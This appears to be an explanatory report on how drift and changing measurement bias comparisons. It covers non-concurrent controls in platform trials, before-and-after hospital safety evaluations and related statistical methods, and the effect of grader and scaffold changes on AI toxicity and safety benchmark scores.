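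Suppose a trial tests drugs A and B against a shared control, and patients with poor kidney function can't receive B. Of the 200 control patients, 100 have poor kidney function and respond 30% of the time, while 100 have normal kidney function and respond 50% of the time. Drug B has no effect, so its patients, who all have normal kidney function, also respond 50% of the time. Comparing them with all the controls, who average 40%, makes B appear to raise the response rate by 10 percentage points. Adjusting for enrollment period doesn't remove this error, because everyone enrolled in the same period.

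Marschner and Schou therefore adjust for cohort, a group of patients randomised under the same design. In the example, only the control patients with normal kidney function belong to the same cohort as the patients on B, and comparing within that cohort gives a difference of zero. In their simulations, time-adjusted analyses could be biased where cohort-adjusted ones were not.

Patients from other cohorts can still contribute indirectly, as in network meta-analysis, if treatment effects are similar across cohorts. Marschner and Schou recommend reporting that contribution separately whenever an analysis uses non-concurrent controls.

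### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers concurrent controls for the main comparison. Its current text on platform trials and related designs is a non-binding draft, *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026). The FDA issued it on 24 June to replace a draft from December 2023 and asked for comments by 24 August.

According to the draft, the control group for the primary comparison should generally "preserve randomization and include only concurrently eligible control participants". This excludes earlier controls, as well as patients who enrolled at the right time but could not have received the drug, such as those with poor kidney function in the example. The FDA warns that earlier controls can bias the estimate and change error rates even if analysts try to adjust for drift.

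The draft allows exceptions in "rare circumstances". The FDA considers the added precision most relevant in early exploratory trials and in rare diseases where recruitment is difficult. A sponsor who wants to use earlier controls as part of the main evidence for a drug should raise the matter early and explain:

- whether concurrent controls alone would be feasible
- how likely conditions are to change during the trial
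- how many earlier controls the analysis would use, and how long before the new arm they enrolled
- how the analysis would handle drift, and what it assumes

The sponsor and the FDA should agree on the plan before the trial starts. Otherwise a sponsor could propose adding earlier controls after seeing that the concurrent ones had done unusually well or badly. The FDA suggests several possible methods without ranking them: adjustment for calendar time and patient characteristics, Bayesian borrowing, and network meta-analysis. It also expects a sensitivity analysis, such as one that uses only concurrent controls or gives them more weight. The analysis should also account for any change in the allocation ratio during the trial, even when all the controls are concurrent.

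A second draft, from January 2026, is more open to borrowing. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarises recommendations for trials whose main conclusion rests on Bayesian methods. The law firm Goodwin's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026) lists, among the draft's examples, adding external or non-concurrent controls to a concurrent control group. The trade publication BioPharm International (2026) reports that the draft also discusses cancer platform trials whose models allow for changes in outcomes over time.

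*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) identifies three main requirements in the Bayesian draft. Sponsors should define success in terms of posterior probabilities, justify the prior and include safeguards on borrowing, and evaluate the design's performance in advance. The two drafts are compatible, since the Bayesian draft covers how to borrow and the master protocols draft restricts when a platform trial should do so. A sponsor who follows the Bayesian draft would still have to justify using earlier controls at all.

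According to RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*, the industry group BIO asked the FDA to distinguish time-adjusted from cohort-adjusted analyses in the draft guidance. BIO also asked for advice on reporting the effective sample size, which would show readers how much the borrowed data contribute.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been slower to set out a position on platform trials. Citeline's *EMA Consults On Need For New Guide To Enable Confirmatory Platform Trials* reports that the agency proposed a reflection paper on them because it expected such trials to play a growing role in applications to market new drugs. The EMA's slides, *Complex clinical trials*, list concurrent and non-concurrent controls among the planned topics, without specifying when non-concurrent controls are acceptable. They give March 2024 as the initial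 target for a draft, with a note that it might take longer. Later that year Roes still listed the paper as ongoing work.

The EMA is preparing separate advice on controls from outside a trial. Its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) schedules discussion of a draft for the last quarter of 2026 and adoption by the second quarter of 2027.

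## Before-and-after comparisons in observational studies

Outside drug trials, researchers often have no randomised control group. A hospital that introduces a safety programme usually applies it everywhere at once and then compares its infection or death rates with those of the year before. Every patient in the comparison group is therefore an early one, so the share q in the formula for pooled controls, e + qd, equals 1. The change from before to after is e + d, the effect of the programme plus all of the drift.

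Hospitals also tend to start programmes after a bad year, so regression to the mean adds to the apparent improvement. And when one hospital is worried about a problem, others usually are too. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call the result a rising tide. Public concern about hospital infections, for example, leads someone to set up and evaluate a formal programme, but also leads hospitals outside the programme to promote hand washing. Infections then fall everywhere, and evaluators without a control group attribute the whole fall to the programme.

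### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) describes the programme of that name as the first major effort to improve patient safety in the UK. The programme tried to change whole hospitals, through leadership and safety culture as well as specific measures such as infection control. Nine English hospitals took part in its second phase, from March 2007 to September 2009. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared them with nine matched control hospitals before and after the programme, using staff surveys, case notes of medical and surgical patients, the amount of soap and hand rub used, and outcomes such as infections and deaths.

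The programme and control hospitals improved at about the same rate on many measures. Across both groups, the odds that staff monitored a patient's breathing rate properly six hours after admission roughly doubled (adjusted odds ratio 2.1, 99% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.3). Use of soap and alcohol rub rose sharply, and infections with *Clostridium difficile* and the resistant bacterium MRSA fell. The only staff survey score that changed differently in the two groups favoured the control hospitals, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

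In the programme hospitals, the use of a recommended pneumonia severity score rose from 2% of patients to 42%. In the control hospitals, it rose from 2% to 21%, so about half of the increase happened without the programme, which a study without controls would have missed. Benning and colleagues concluded that care was improving across the National Health Service (NHS), probably because of other safety policies and a growing professional consensus. They added that they might have reached a different conclusion without concurrent controls.

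Chen and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence that can support attributing an improvement to a wider trend rather than to the programme being studied. The strongest is data showing similar improvement across the whole health system, followed by signs that the hospitals in the study had started to improve before the programme began. Interviews with staff come next, and press articles and government reports last. Both of the strongest kinds exist for the Safer Patients Initiative. Monitoring of patients was already improving before the second phase, and separate data for the whole of England showed more hand washing and fewer infections over the same years.

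### Matching Michigan

Intensive care units use central venous catheters to give drugs and monitor patients, but these tubes can cause bloodstream infections. A programme in the US state of Michigan reported that the rate of these infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days in 103 units. England tried to repeat this success with Matching Michigan, which ran from April 2009 to March 2011. It trained staff in clean insertion and care of catheters, worked on safety culture and set up a national system for reporting infections. Of England's 223 intensive care units, 215 sent in data.

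In adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last quarter, a drop of 60%. A simple before-and-after study would have stopped there and reported a success. The evaluators could look further because the units joined in four clusters at different times, and three of their findings pointed to a wider trend:

- Each new cluster entered the programme with an infection rate close to the level that the previous cluster had reached after its training.
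- The decline did not speed up after units received training in the new practices.
- Infections that patients had acquired before they reached intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel with those acquired inside.

Changes in measurement could also have contributed to the fall. Units counted their own infections, and staff who knew that others were watching the figures may have classified doubtful cases differently. Outside reviewers checked the notes of 177 patients from 17 units and agreed with the local classification 94% of the time. But they could only check patients whose blood had been tested, and the number of blood tests in those units ranged from 5 to 40 per 100 patient days. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* also notes that detection, diagnosis and reporting varied substantially,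 and says the 60% fall followed both the interventions and system-wide changes.

### How large the bias is in medicine

*Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared 50 randomised trials with 56 historically controlled studies of the same six treatments. The new treatment did better than the control in 79% of the historically controlled studies but only 20% of the randomised trials. Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of study. Most of the disagreement arose because the historical controls generally fared worse than the randomised ones.

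The gap between 79% and 20% overstates the bias because it is based on the studies' conclusions and ignores the size of the effects. Some of the randomised trials were too small to detect a real benefit, and researchers may have been less willing to publish historically controlled studies with disappointing results.

Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, estimated the size of the bias in percentage points. Planners of a randomised trial have to predict how the control group will do to calculate how many patients they need. Moroz and colleagues reasoned that a study with historical controls would have used the past data behind this prediction as its comparison group. They compared the predicted and actual control group results for 48 randomised comparisons in childhood cancer. Positive figures in the table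 favour the new treatment.

| Comparison | Median benefit | Mean benefit (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment against randomised controls | 2.0 points | 3.2 points (0.2 to 6.3) |
| New treatment against predicted controls | 6.5 points | 7.0 points (3.9 to 10.1) |

On average, more than half of the apparent benefit over past patients would have come from an outdated comparison group. The controls did better than predicted in 34 of 47 cases and worse in 12. Their results ranged from 23 points below the prediction to 34 above it, so an analyst can't correct a historical comparison by subtracting the average error of 3.8 points.

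Drift is only one possible reason for the gap. The planners may have been too pessimistic, and patients who join trials can differ from earlier patients with the same disease. Moroz and colleagues also mention better supportive care and changes in diagnosis. For instance, newer scanners find small tumours that older ones missed, so some patients who would have been classed as early-stage are now classed as advanced. These patients would have been the sickest in the early-stage group but are among the healthiest in the advanced group, so average survival rises in both groups even if nobody lives longer.

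The Australian MERIT trial of hospital emergency teams found a much larger discrepancy of this kind. An earlier study had put the rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care at 26 per 1,000 admissions. The trial measured a rate of about 7 per 1,000 before any hospital had introduced a team. Comparing the rate under the new teams with the older figure would have suggested a fall of nearly three-quarters. In the randomised comparison, the rate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

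In *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies*, Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues (2003) isolated the bias by building artificial studies from two large randomised trials, one in stroke and one in carotid artery surgery. They compared treated patients from one period with controls from an earlier one, then checked the result against the randomised result. Each comparison used patients from a single trial, so definitions and procedures were the same for everyone. The historical controls still produced systematic errors, whose direction depended on how the mix of patients was changing. Some errors were large enough to produce a false finding of benefit or harm.

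Deeks and colleagues then tried four ways of adjusting for patient characteristics, and none removed the bias adequately. Logistic regression made it worse on average. They found that adjustment works only when a single factor determines which patients end up in which group, which is unrealistic. Their review of eight earlier comparisons found that randomised and non-randomised studies of the same treatment sometimes, but not always, disagree, and that other differences between the studies can often explain the agreement or disagreement. The bias from historical controls is therefore a serious risk in any single study, but its size in one field does not reliably predict its size in another.

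Past data can still help catch false positives in randomised trials, a use Peto and Pike recommended. If a new treatment beats its randomised controls, but those controls did much worse than similar patients in earlier studies, the result is probably due to chance.

### Difference-in-differences

The evaluation of the Safer Patients Initiative relied on a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the treated group:

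(treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose a group of hospitals introduces a programme to get antibiotics to patients with severe infections within an hour.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme hospitals | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| Control hospitals | 72% | 77% | +5 points |
| Difference in differences | | | +1 point |

The programme hospitals improved by 6 points, but the control hospitals improved by 5 without the programme, so the programme's estimated effect is 1 point. The two groups do not have to start at the same level, because each is compared with its own baseline.

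The method assumes that the programme and control hospitals would have drifted by the same amount without the programme, an assumption known as parallel trends. If the programme hospitals would have changed by d₁ and the control hospitals changed by d₀, the method estimates e + (d₁ − d₀), where e is the programme's effect. Platform trials rely on the same equal-trend assumption, but it has less support here. Platform trials assign patients to arms at random, while hospitals that volunteer for a safety programme may be more ambitious than others and might have improved faster anyway. Several measurements taken before the programme can show whether the groups were moving together then, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

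The second subtraction also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 patients per group in each period, the 6-point rise has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10 points. The interval for the 1-point difference runs from about −4 to 6, and it would be even wider after accounting for the tendency of patients in the same hospital to receive similar care. The data are therefore consistent both with a programme that had no effect and with one that produced nearly all of the improvement.

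The death rates in the Safer Patients Initiative show how the parallel-trends assumption can fail. Among the medical patients whose notes the evaluators reviewed, mortality rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in the control hospitals and fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in the programme hospitals. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the programme would appear to have prevented 8 deaths per 100 patients, and the result was statistically significant (P = 0.043). But reviewers judged fewer than 8% of the deaths to be avoidable, so preventing every avoidable death in the programme hospitals would have lowered their 10.3% rate by less than one percentage point. Benning and colleagues therefore concluded that avoidable deaths could not explain the divergence. The large gap in mortality at the start already suggested that the two groups had different kinds of patients.

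The result also depends on the choice of scale. On the odds scale, the rise in pneumonia scoring was 2.1 times as large in the programme hospitals as in the controls, but the 99% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 11.1, so Benning and colleagues reported no significant effect. The odds ratio is so uncertain because only one patient in each group had received a score at the start. In percentage points, the programme hospitals gained 20 more than the controls, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 38. That interval is a rough calculation that ignores the grouping of patients within hospitals. Pneumonia scoring was also one of many outcomes, so it could have reached significance by chance. Even so, the result is weaker evidence that the programme had no effect than "no significant difference" suggests.

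### Interrupted time series

An analyst without a control group can use a longer record of the same hospital. An interrupted time series fits a line to the outcomes before the programme, extends it into the later period and measures how far the actual outcomes depart from it. For month t, a common version is

expected outcome = a + bt + cA + gAk,

where A is 0 before the programme and 1 afterwards, and k is the number of months since it started. The old trend is b, the immediate jump is c and the change in slope is g. The estimated effect after k months is c + gk.

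Suppose a hospital's infection rate falls by 0.1 per month for ten months before a programme and for ten months after it. The average for the second ten months is 1.0 lower than for the first ten, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count all of that difference as the programme's effect. The time series shows no jump or change in slope, so the estimated effect is zero. The Matching Michigan evaluators used the same reasoning when they tested whether the decline sped up after training.

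Chen and colleagues describe a similar case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which introduced standard care plans for three kinds of surgery in the 1990s to shorten hospital stays. Stays shortened substantially, but they had already begun to fall at Brigham and neighbouring hospitals in the two years before the plans. The average US hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 in 1995.

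The method assumes that the old trend would have continued. If another policy began in the same month, the analysis can't separate the two effects. The trend might also have changed on its own. Infection rates can't fall in a straight line forever, and the easiest improvements usually come first. If the hospital's infection rate was about to level off and the programme kept it falling, the analysis would show no effect, although the programme caused all of the later improvement.

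A short record makes the problem worse, because a line through three or four points could have almost any slope. In *How to study improvement interventions*, Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) advise taking multiple measurements before and after a programme, whether or not there is a control group. They also discuss control charts, a simpler tool that plots an outcome over time and flags values more than three standard deviations from the average. A chart with 25 points will produce a false alarm 6.5% of the time even when the process is stable. A true alarm indicates that something has changed, but staff still have to find the cause.

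Chen and colleagues recommend combining the time series with a control group. The control group shows changes that affect everyone in the same month, and the earlier measurements show whether the two groups were following similar trends.

### Stepped-wedge rollouts

Managers who want every hospital to get a programme may still be able to introduce it in stages. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the hospitals start without the programme and then receive it in random order. Chen and colleagues suggest this design for evaluations under changing conditions, partly because it is often easier to organise than a trial that leaves half the hospitals without the programme.

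The way the design spreads treatment over time makes drift especially dangerous. In this example, three groups of hospitals adopt a programme that has no effect, one group after another, while performance everywhere rises by 3 points per period. Bold figures come from periods with the programme.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | **63%** | **66%** | **69%** |
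| Group B | 60% | 63% | **66%** | **69%** |
| Group C | 60% | 63% | 66% | **69%** |

The bold figures average 67% and the others 62%, so the programme appears to add 5 points. Randomising the order does not prevent this, because treated periods come later than untreated ones whatever the order. The analyst has to include time in the model, usually with

expected outcome = hospital level + period effect + e × (1 with the programme, 0 without).

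In the example, the period effects absorb the 3-point rises and the estimate of e is zero. Like the period regression for platform trials, this model assumes that drift is the same in every group. It also assumes that the programme has its full effect immediately, which is doubtful for anything that depends on training and habits.

Suppose the programme adds 2 points in a group's first period, 4 in its second and 6 in its third. With three equal groups, the model estimates an effect of only 1 point, less than the smallest true effect. When group C adopts the programme in period 4, the model compares C's improvement partly with that of group A, which is still improving because it started earlier. The model therefore subtracts A's growing benefit as if it were drift. Estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure avoids this error but leaves less data for each estimate.

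Matching Michigan was rolled out in steps, without randomisation because the clusters were mostly regions. Comparing the clusters still helped the evaluators recognise the wider trend.

### Synthetic controls

Sometimes only one hospital or region adopts a programme, and no other is similar enough to serve as its control. The synthetic control method builds a comparison from several. The analyst chooses weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the untreated hospitals follows the treated hospital as closely as possible before the programme. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards:

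effect in year t = treated outcome − (w₁ × outcome of hospital 1 + w₂ × outcome of hospital 2 + …).

Here are invented infection rates for a hospital that starts a programme in year 4:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme hospital | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Hospital P | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Hospital Q | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 25% P and 75% Q | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

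The mixture of P and Q matches the programme hospital in all three earlier years, although neither resembles it alone. In year 4, the programme hospital's rate fell by 0.7 and the mixture's fell by 0.5, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.2.

The method assumes that the weighted average of untreated hospitals would have continued to track the programme hospital without the programme. With many untreated hospitals and only a few earlier years, some weighted average will nearly always fit well by chance, and such a match has little predictive value. The method also fails if something else happens only at the programme hospital, such as the opening of a new ward. A hospital with the worst record in the country has no good match, because an average with positive weights can't be more extreme than the hospitals in it.

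To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, analysts often repeat the calculation for each untreated hospital as though it had received the programme. If the hospital that did receive it has the largest gap among all 20 hospitals, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 20, provided the hospitals are comparable.

### When the control group learns from the programme

All the methods that use other hospitals as controls assume that the programme did not affect those hospitals. But the ideas in a safety programme are often simple and public, and control hospitals may copy them. If the programme has an effect e and the control hospitals pick up a share s of it, difference-in-differences estimates (1 − s)e. In the antibiotic example, the estimated effect shrank from 6 points to 1. The data would look the same if there had been no drift, the programme had raised performance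 by 6 points, and the control hospitals had gained 5 points by copying it.

Researchers call this contamination, and Chen and colleagues explain how to distinguish it from a rising tide. Contamination spreads from the programme hospitals to the controls, so it can only begin once the programme has started. A rising tide also reaches hospitals outside the study and may begin earlier. Contamination is very unlikely in the Safer Patients Initiative because the evaluators chose the control hospitals afterwards and collected their data from existing records. Staff at those hospitals did not know at the time that their hospitals were controls.

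The answer is less clear for Matching Michigan. The training materials were on a public website from the start, and units waiting to join may have worked harder because they knew their turn was coming. Observers who visited intensive care units for the study *Explaining Matching Michigan* found that staff knew and widely used the recommended catheter practices even in the two units that had not joined. But those units could have learned about the practices without the English programme, because the original Michigan results were already famous and the government had issued its own guidance on catheters in 2007. In 11 of the 17 participating units that the observers studied, the main or only response to the programme was to start collecting infection data, so it seems to have added little to what staff in those units were already doing.

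Even without contamination, a null result applies only to the conditions of the study. A hospital that already uses alcohol rub, for example, gains little from a second campaign to introduce it. In the Safer Patients Initiative, more than 94% of surgical patients were already receiving antibiotics to prevent infection as recommended, and more than 98% were receiving measures against blood clots, so there was little room to improve on either. An intervention can still have a measurable benefit when outcomes are improving generally. Chen and colleagues cite a training programme for operating-room teams that significantly reduced surgical deaths, although annual mortality was also falling by 7% in the control group.

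An NHS manager deciding whether to pay for a programme on top of existing national campaigns needs to know its extra benefit, which difference-in-differences is designed to estimate. A health ministry in a country without such campaigns would want to know what the programme achieves on its own, which the English results can't establish.

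## When the scoring tool or test set-up for AI changes

AI researchers can save a system's outputs and grade the same text again years later. Apart from chance variation in the grader, any difference between the two sets of grades comes from a change in the grader. Hospital evaluators, by contrast, can rarely separate a change in measurement from a change in patients or care.

### How outputs become a score

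In a typical toxicity test, a researcher gives a language model a prompt, often the first half of a sentence, and the model writes a continuation. A grader scores the continuation between 0 and 1. The researcher counts it as toxic if the score exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5, and reports the share of toxic continuations.

The threshold can turn a small change in the grader into a large change in the result. Suppose four continuations score 0.72, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.20, and the first three count as toxic. If an update to the grader lowers every score by 0.08, only the first still counts as toxic, and the toxic share falls from 75% to 25%.

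The method of averaging matters too. Some tests generate 25 continuations per prompt and report the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. If 2% of continuations count as toxic, independently of each other, the test reports 40%. If a more lenient grader counts only 1% as toxic, it reports 22%.

Write S(system, grader) for the score that a grader gives to a system's outputs. A developer who grades a new system today but copies the old system's score from an earlier report calculates

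S(new, today's grader) − S(old, earlier grader) = [S(new, today's grader) − S(old, today's grader)] + [S(old, today's grader) − S(old, earlier grader)].

The first bracket is the difference between the systems as today's grader measures it. The second bracket is grader drift. It corresponds to d in the before-and-after formula e + d, but a developer who kept the old outputs can measure it directly.

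### Old texts, new toxicity scores

Perspective API is a free online service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and has retrained its model several times, often without telling users. In 2020, researchers used the API to build RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) sent the same texts through the service again in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

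| | Scored before September 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% on these counts, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

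Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even if the new version is more accurate. Many of the largest changes do look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with obscene compound words rose from below 0.2 to above 0.5.

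The retraining also affected HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 language models by early 2023. Models joined HELM at different times, like arms in a platform trial, and their toxicity scores were not updated afterwards. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs in April 2023, the share rated toxic changed for 13 models and the toxicity ranking changed for 24. Among OpenAI's models, text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic), and text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its score stayed the same.

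The ranks exaggerate the change because many models had similar scores. The toxic share for text-curie-001 fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, a range that included many other models. The least toxic models stayed near the top, and the newest models kept their scores because HELM had graded them recently. Still, some of the benchmark's comparisons were already out of date when it was only about six months old.

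### A mitigation with inherited baselines

Copying baselines from an earlier paper saves researchers from rerunning rival methods. UDDIA's developers compared their method, which adjusts a model's word choice as it generates text, with baselines from a 2021 paper. Their main measure was expected maximum toxicity, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts.

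UDDIA's published result was 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the difference.

The baselines were scored with an older version of the grader, so a drop of 9.6 points with no change in the text makes the original comparison hard to trust. Suppose a rival method scored 40% in the earlier paper, but the current version would give the same outputs 30%. A new method that scores 30% today would appear 10 points better, even though the current version rates the two as equally toxic.

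Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the baselines, and the scores did not all change in proportion. They placed the six methods on a scale from 0 for the least toxic to 1 for the most toxic. After rescoring, UDDIA moved 0.11 towards the toxic end, while DAPT, which trains the model further on selected text, moved 0.15 the other way. UDDIA's published scores had therefore made it look less toxic relative to the other methods than it was. Subtracting a constant from the old scores would not have corrected this, just as a period model fails when the arms of a trial drift by different amounts.

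### Rescoring the outputs but not the prompts

Researchers using RealToxicityPrompts usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts, since a toxic prompt is more likely to produce a toxic continuation. Many scored new outputs with the current version of Perspective but kept the prompt labels from 2020. As a result, the "toxic" group included thousands of prompts that the current version would score as non-toxic.

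In this invented example with 500 prompts, both rows have the same outputs and grades, and only the labels on the prompts differ. Fifty borderline prompts count as toxic under the old labels but not the new ones. These prompts lead to toxic outputs 20% of the time.

| Prompt labels | Toxic outputs after toxic prompts | Toxic outputs after non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% of outputs (100 prompts) | 5.0% of outputs (400 prompts) |
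| New | 60% of outputs (50 prompts) | 6.7% of outputs (450 prompts) |

Both percentages rise when the borderline prompts change groups, much as better scanners raised average survival among both early-stage and advanced cancer patients. Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern in real data from five language models. Measured toxicity rose when they updated the prompt labels as well as the output scores, especially for toxic prompts. Keeping the old labels made the models look safer than they were by the grader's current standard.

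### The closure of Perspective API

Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring old outputs before every comparison, but this will soon be impossible with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests after February 2026.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Once it closes, nobody will be able to check those papers' scores or grade a new model's outputs with the same tool. Researchers who have the old outputs can still make a fair comparison by grading both old and new outputs with another tool. If the old outputs were never released, only the published score remains, and no new result will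 be comparable with it.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a replacement grader on the same texts to see how its scores differ from Perspective's. However, the archive contains record identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the texts may no longer be available.

The replacements could drift too. OpenAI's moderation service uses one fixed name for its latest model, so the model behind that name can change. Researchers can download a fixed version of Llama Guard, Meta's open model for classifying harmful text, but its results also depend on a written policy that users can edit. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open models with clear version numbers.

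### Replacing a language model used as a grader

Many safety tests now use a general-purpose language model as the grader, with written instructions on what counts as harmful. Developers have good reason to replace the grader when a better model comes out, but the new one may apply a different standard.

*MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, compared two OpenAI models as graders. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 graded the same 190 replies to attempts to obtain harmful help, with identical instructions. GPT-4o marked 23 replies (12.1%) as full compliance. GPT-5.2 marked only 9 (4.7%), all of which GPT-4o had also marked. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 between two tests could report that successful attacks had fallen by more than half, even if the tested model had not changed.

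A new grader can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a test of one attack on two Anthropic models. With a rule-based grader, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku now looked less safe than Sonnet.

Even rewording the grader's instructions can change a model's score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded them under 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. For GPT-4.1, it varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

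Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the average harmful share changed by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in the other categories. The grader's wording therefore seems to matter most where reasonable people might disagree about what counts as harmful.

Zhang also tried other models as graders but gave them different instructions, which makes the results easy to misread. GLM-5 marked 14.2% of responses as harmful on average and Sonnet 7.9%, but GLM-5 had received the wordings that produced the highest rates with Sonnet. Under those same wordings, Sonnet's average was about 17%, so GLM-5 was slightly more lenient.

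If a new grader differs from the old one by a constant amount, developers can convert the old scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether this works when a grader's successor replaces it. They used research proposals, not safety tests, and compared three pairs of successive models on identical texts:

- Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. This was mainly a general shift, which conversion can largely correct on average.
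- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed examples, but the difference was small and uncertain on ordinary proposals. The size and direction of the shift depended on the quality of the proposal, so no single conversion would work.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. No conversion can recover differences that the grader no longer records.

The Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments might have missed the problem. It also still distinguished good work from bad when grading code reviews. Checking how a model grades one kind of text may therefore be of little use in judging how it grades another.

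Some replacements make much less difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether models had refused requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade a sample of the same responses. The two agreed on 94.7% of 3,451 labels. Developers can't know whether a new grader will change their results until they have run both graders on the same outputs.

### Changing the way the model receives the test

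A score also depends on the software that presents the questions and collects the answers. In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. The institutes traced the difference to how each one extracted the answers and to limits on answer length, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

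That exercise prompted Gringras to study scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's work by calling it several times, giving it tools or splitting up a task. The preregistered study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on 2,617 questions with four set-ups. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 of the resulting 62,808 observations. Of the 2,696 excluded, 2,000 were responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been used instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro.

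The questions came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

| Set-up | Safe responses | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the model | 75.9% | |
| ReAct: the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
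| Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce: the model splits the question, answers the parts and combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent. ReAct and the multi-agent set-up met that standard, but map-reduce did not. Much of map-reduce's effect seems to come from a change in the test. Most questions were multiple-choice, but the program usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Restoring the options for a sample of 200 questions recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

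Individual models' scores changed much more than the averages did. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. If a developer had measured Llama 4 directly and later tested a new version through map-reduce, the change of set-up alone could have looked like an 18.8-point improvement.

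In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. These gaps combine the effects of format and grader, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key and a language model graded the open-ended ones.

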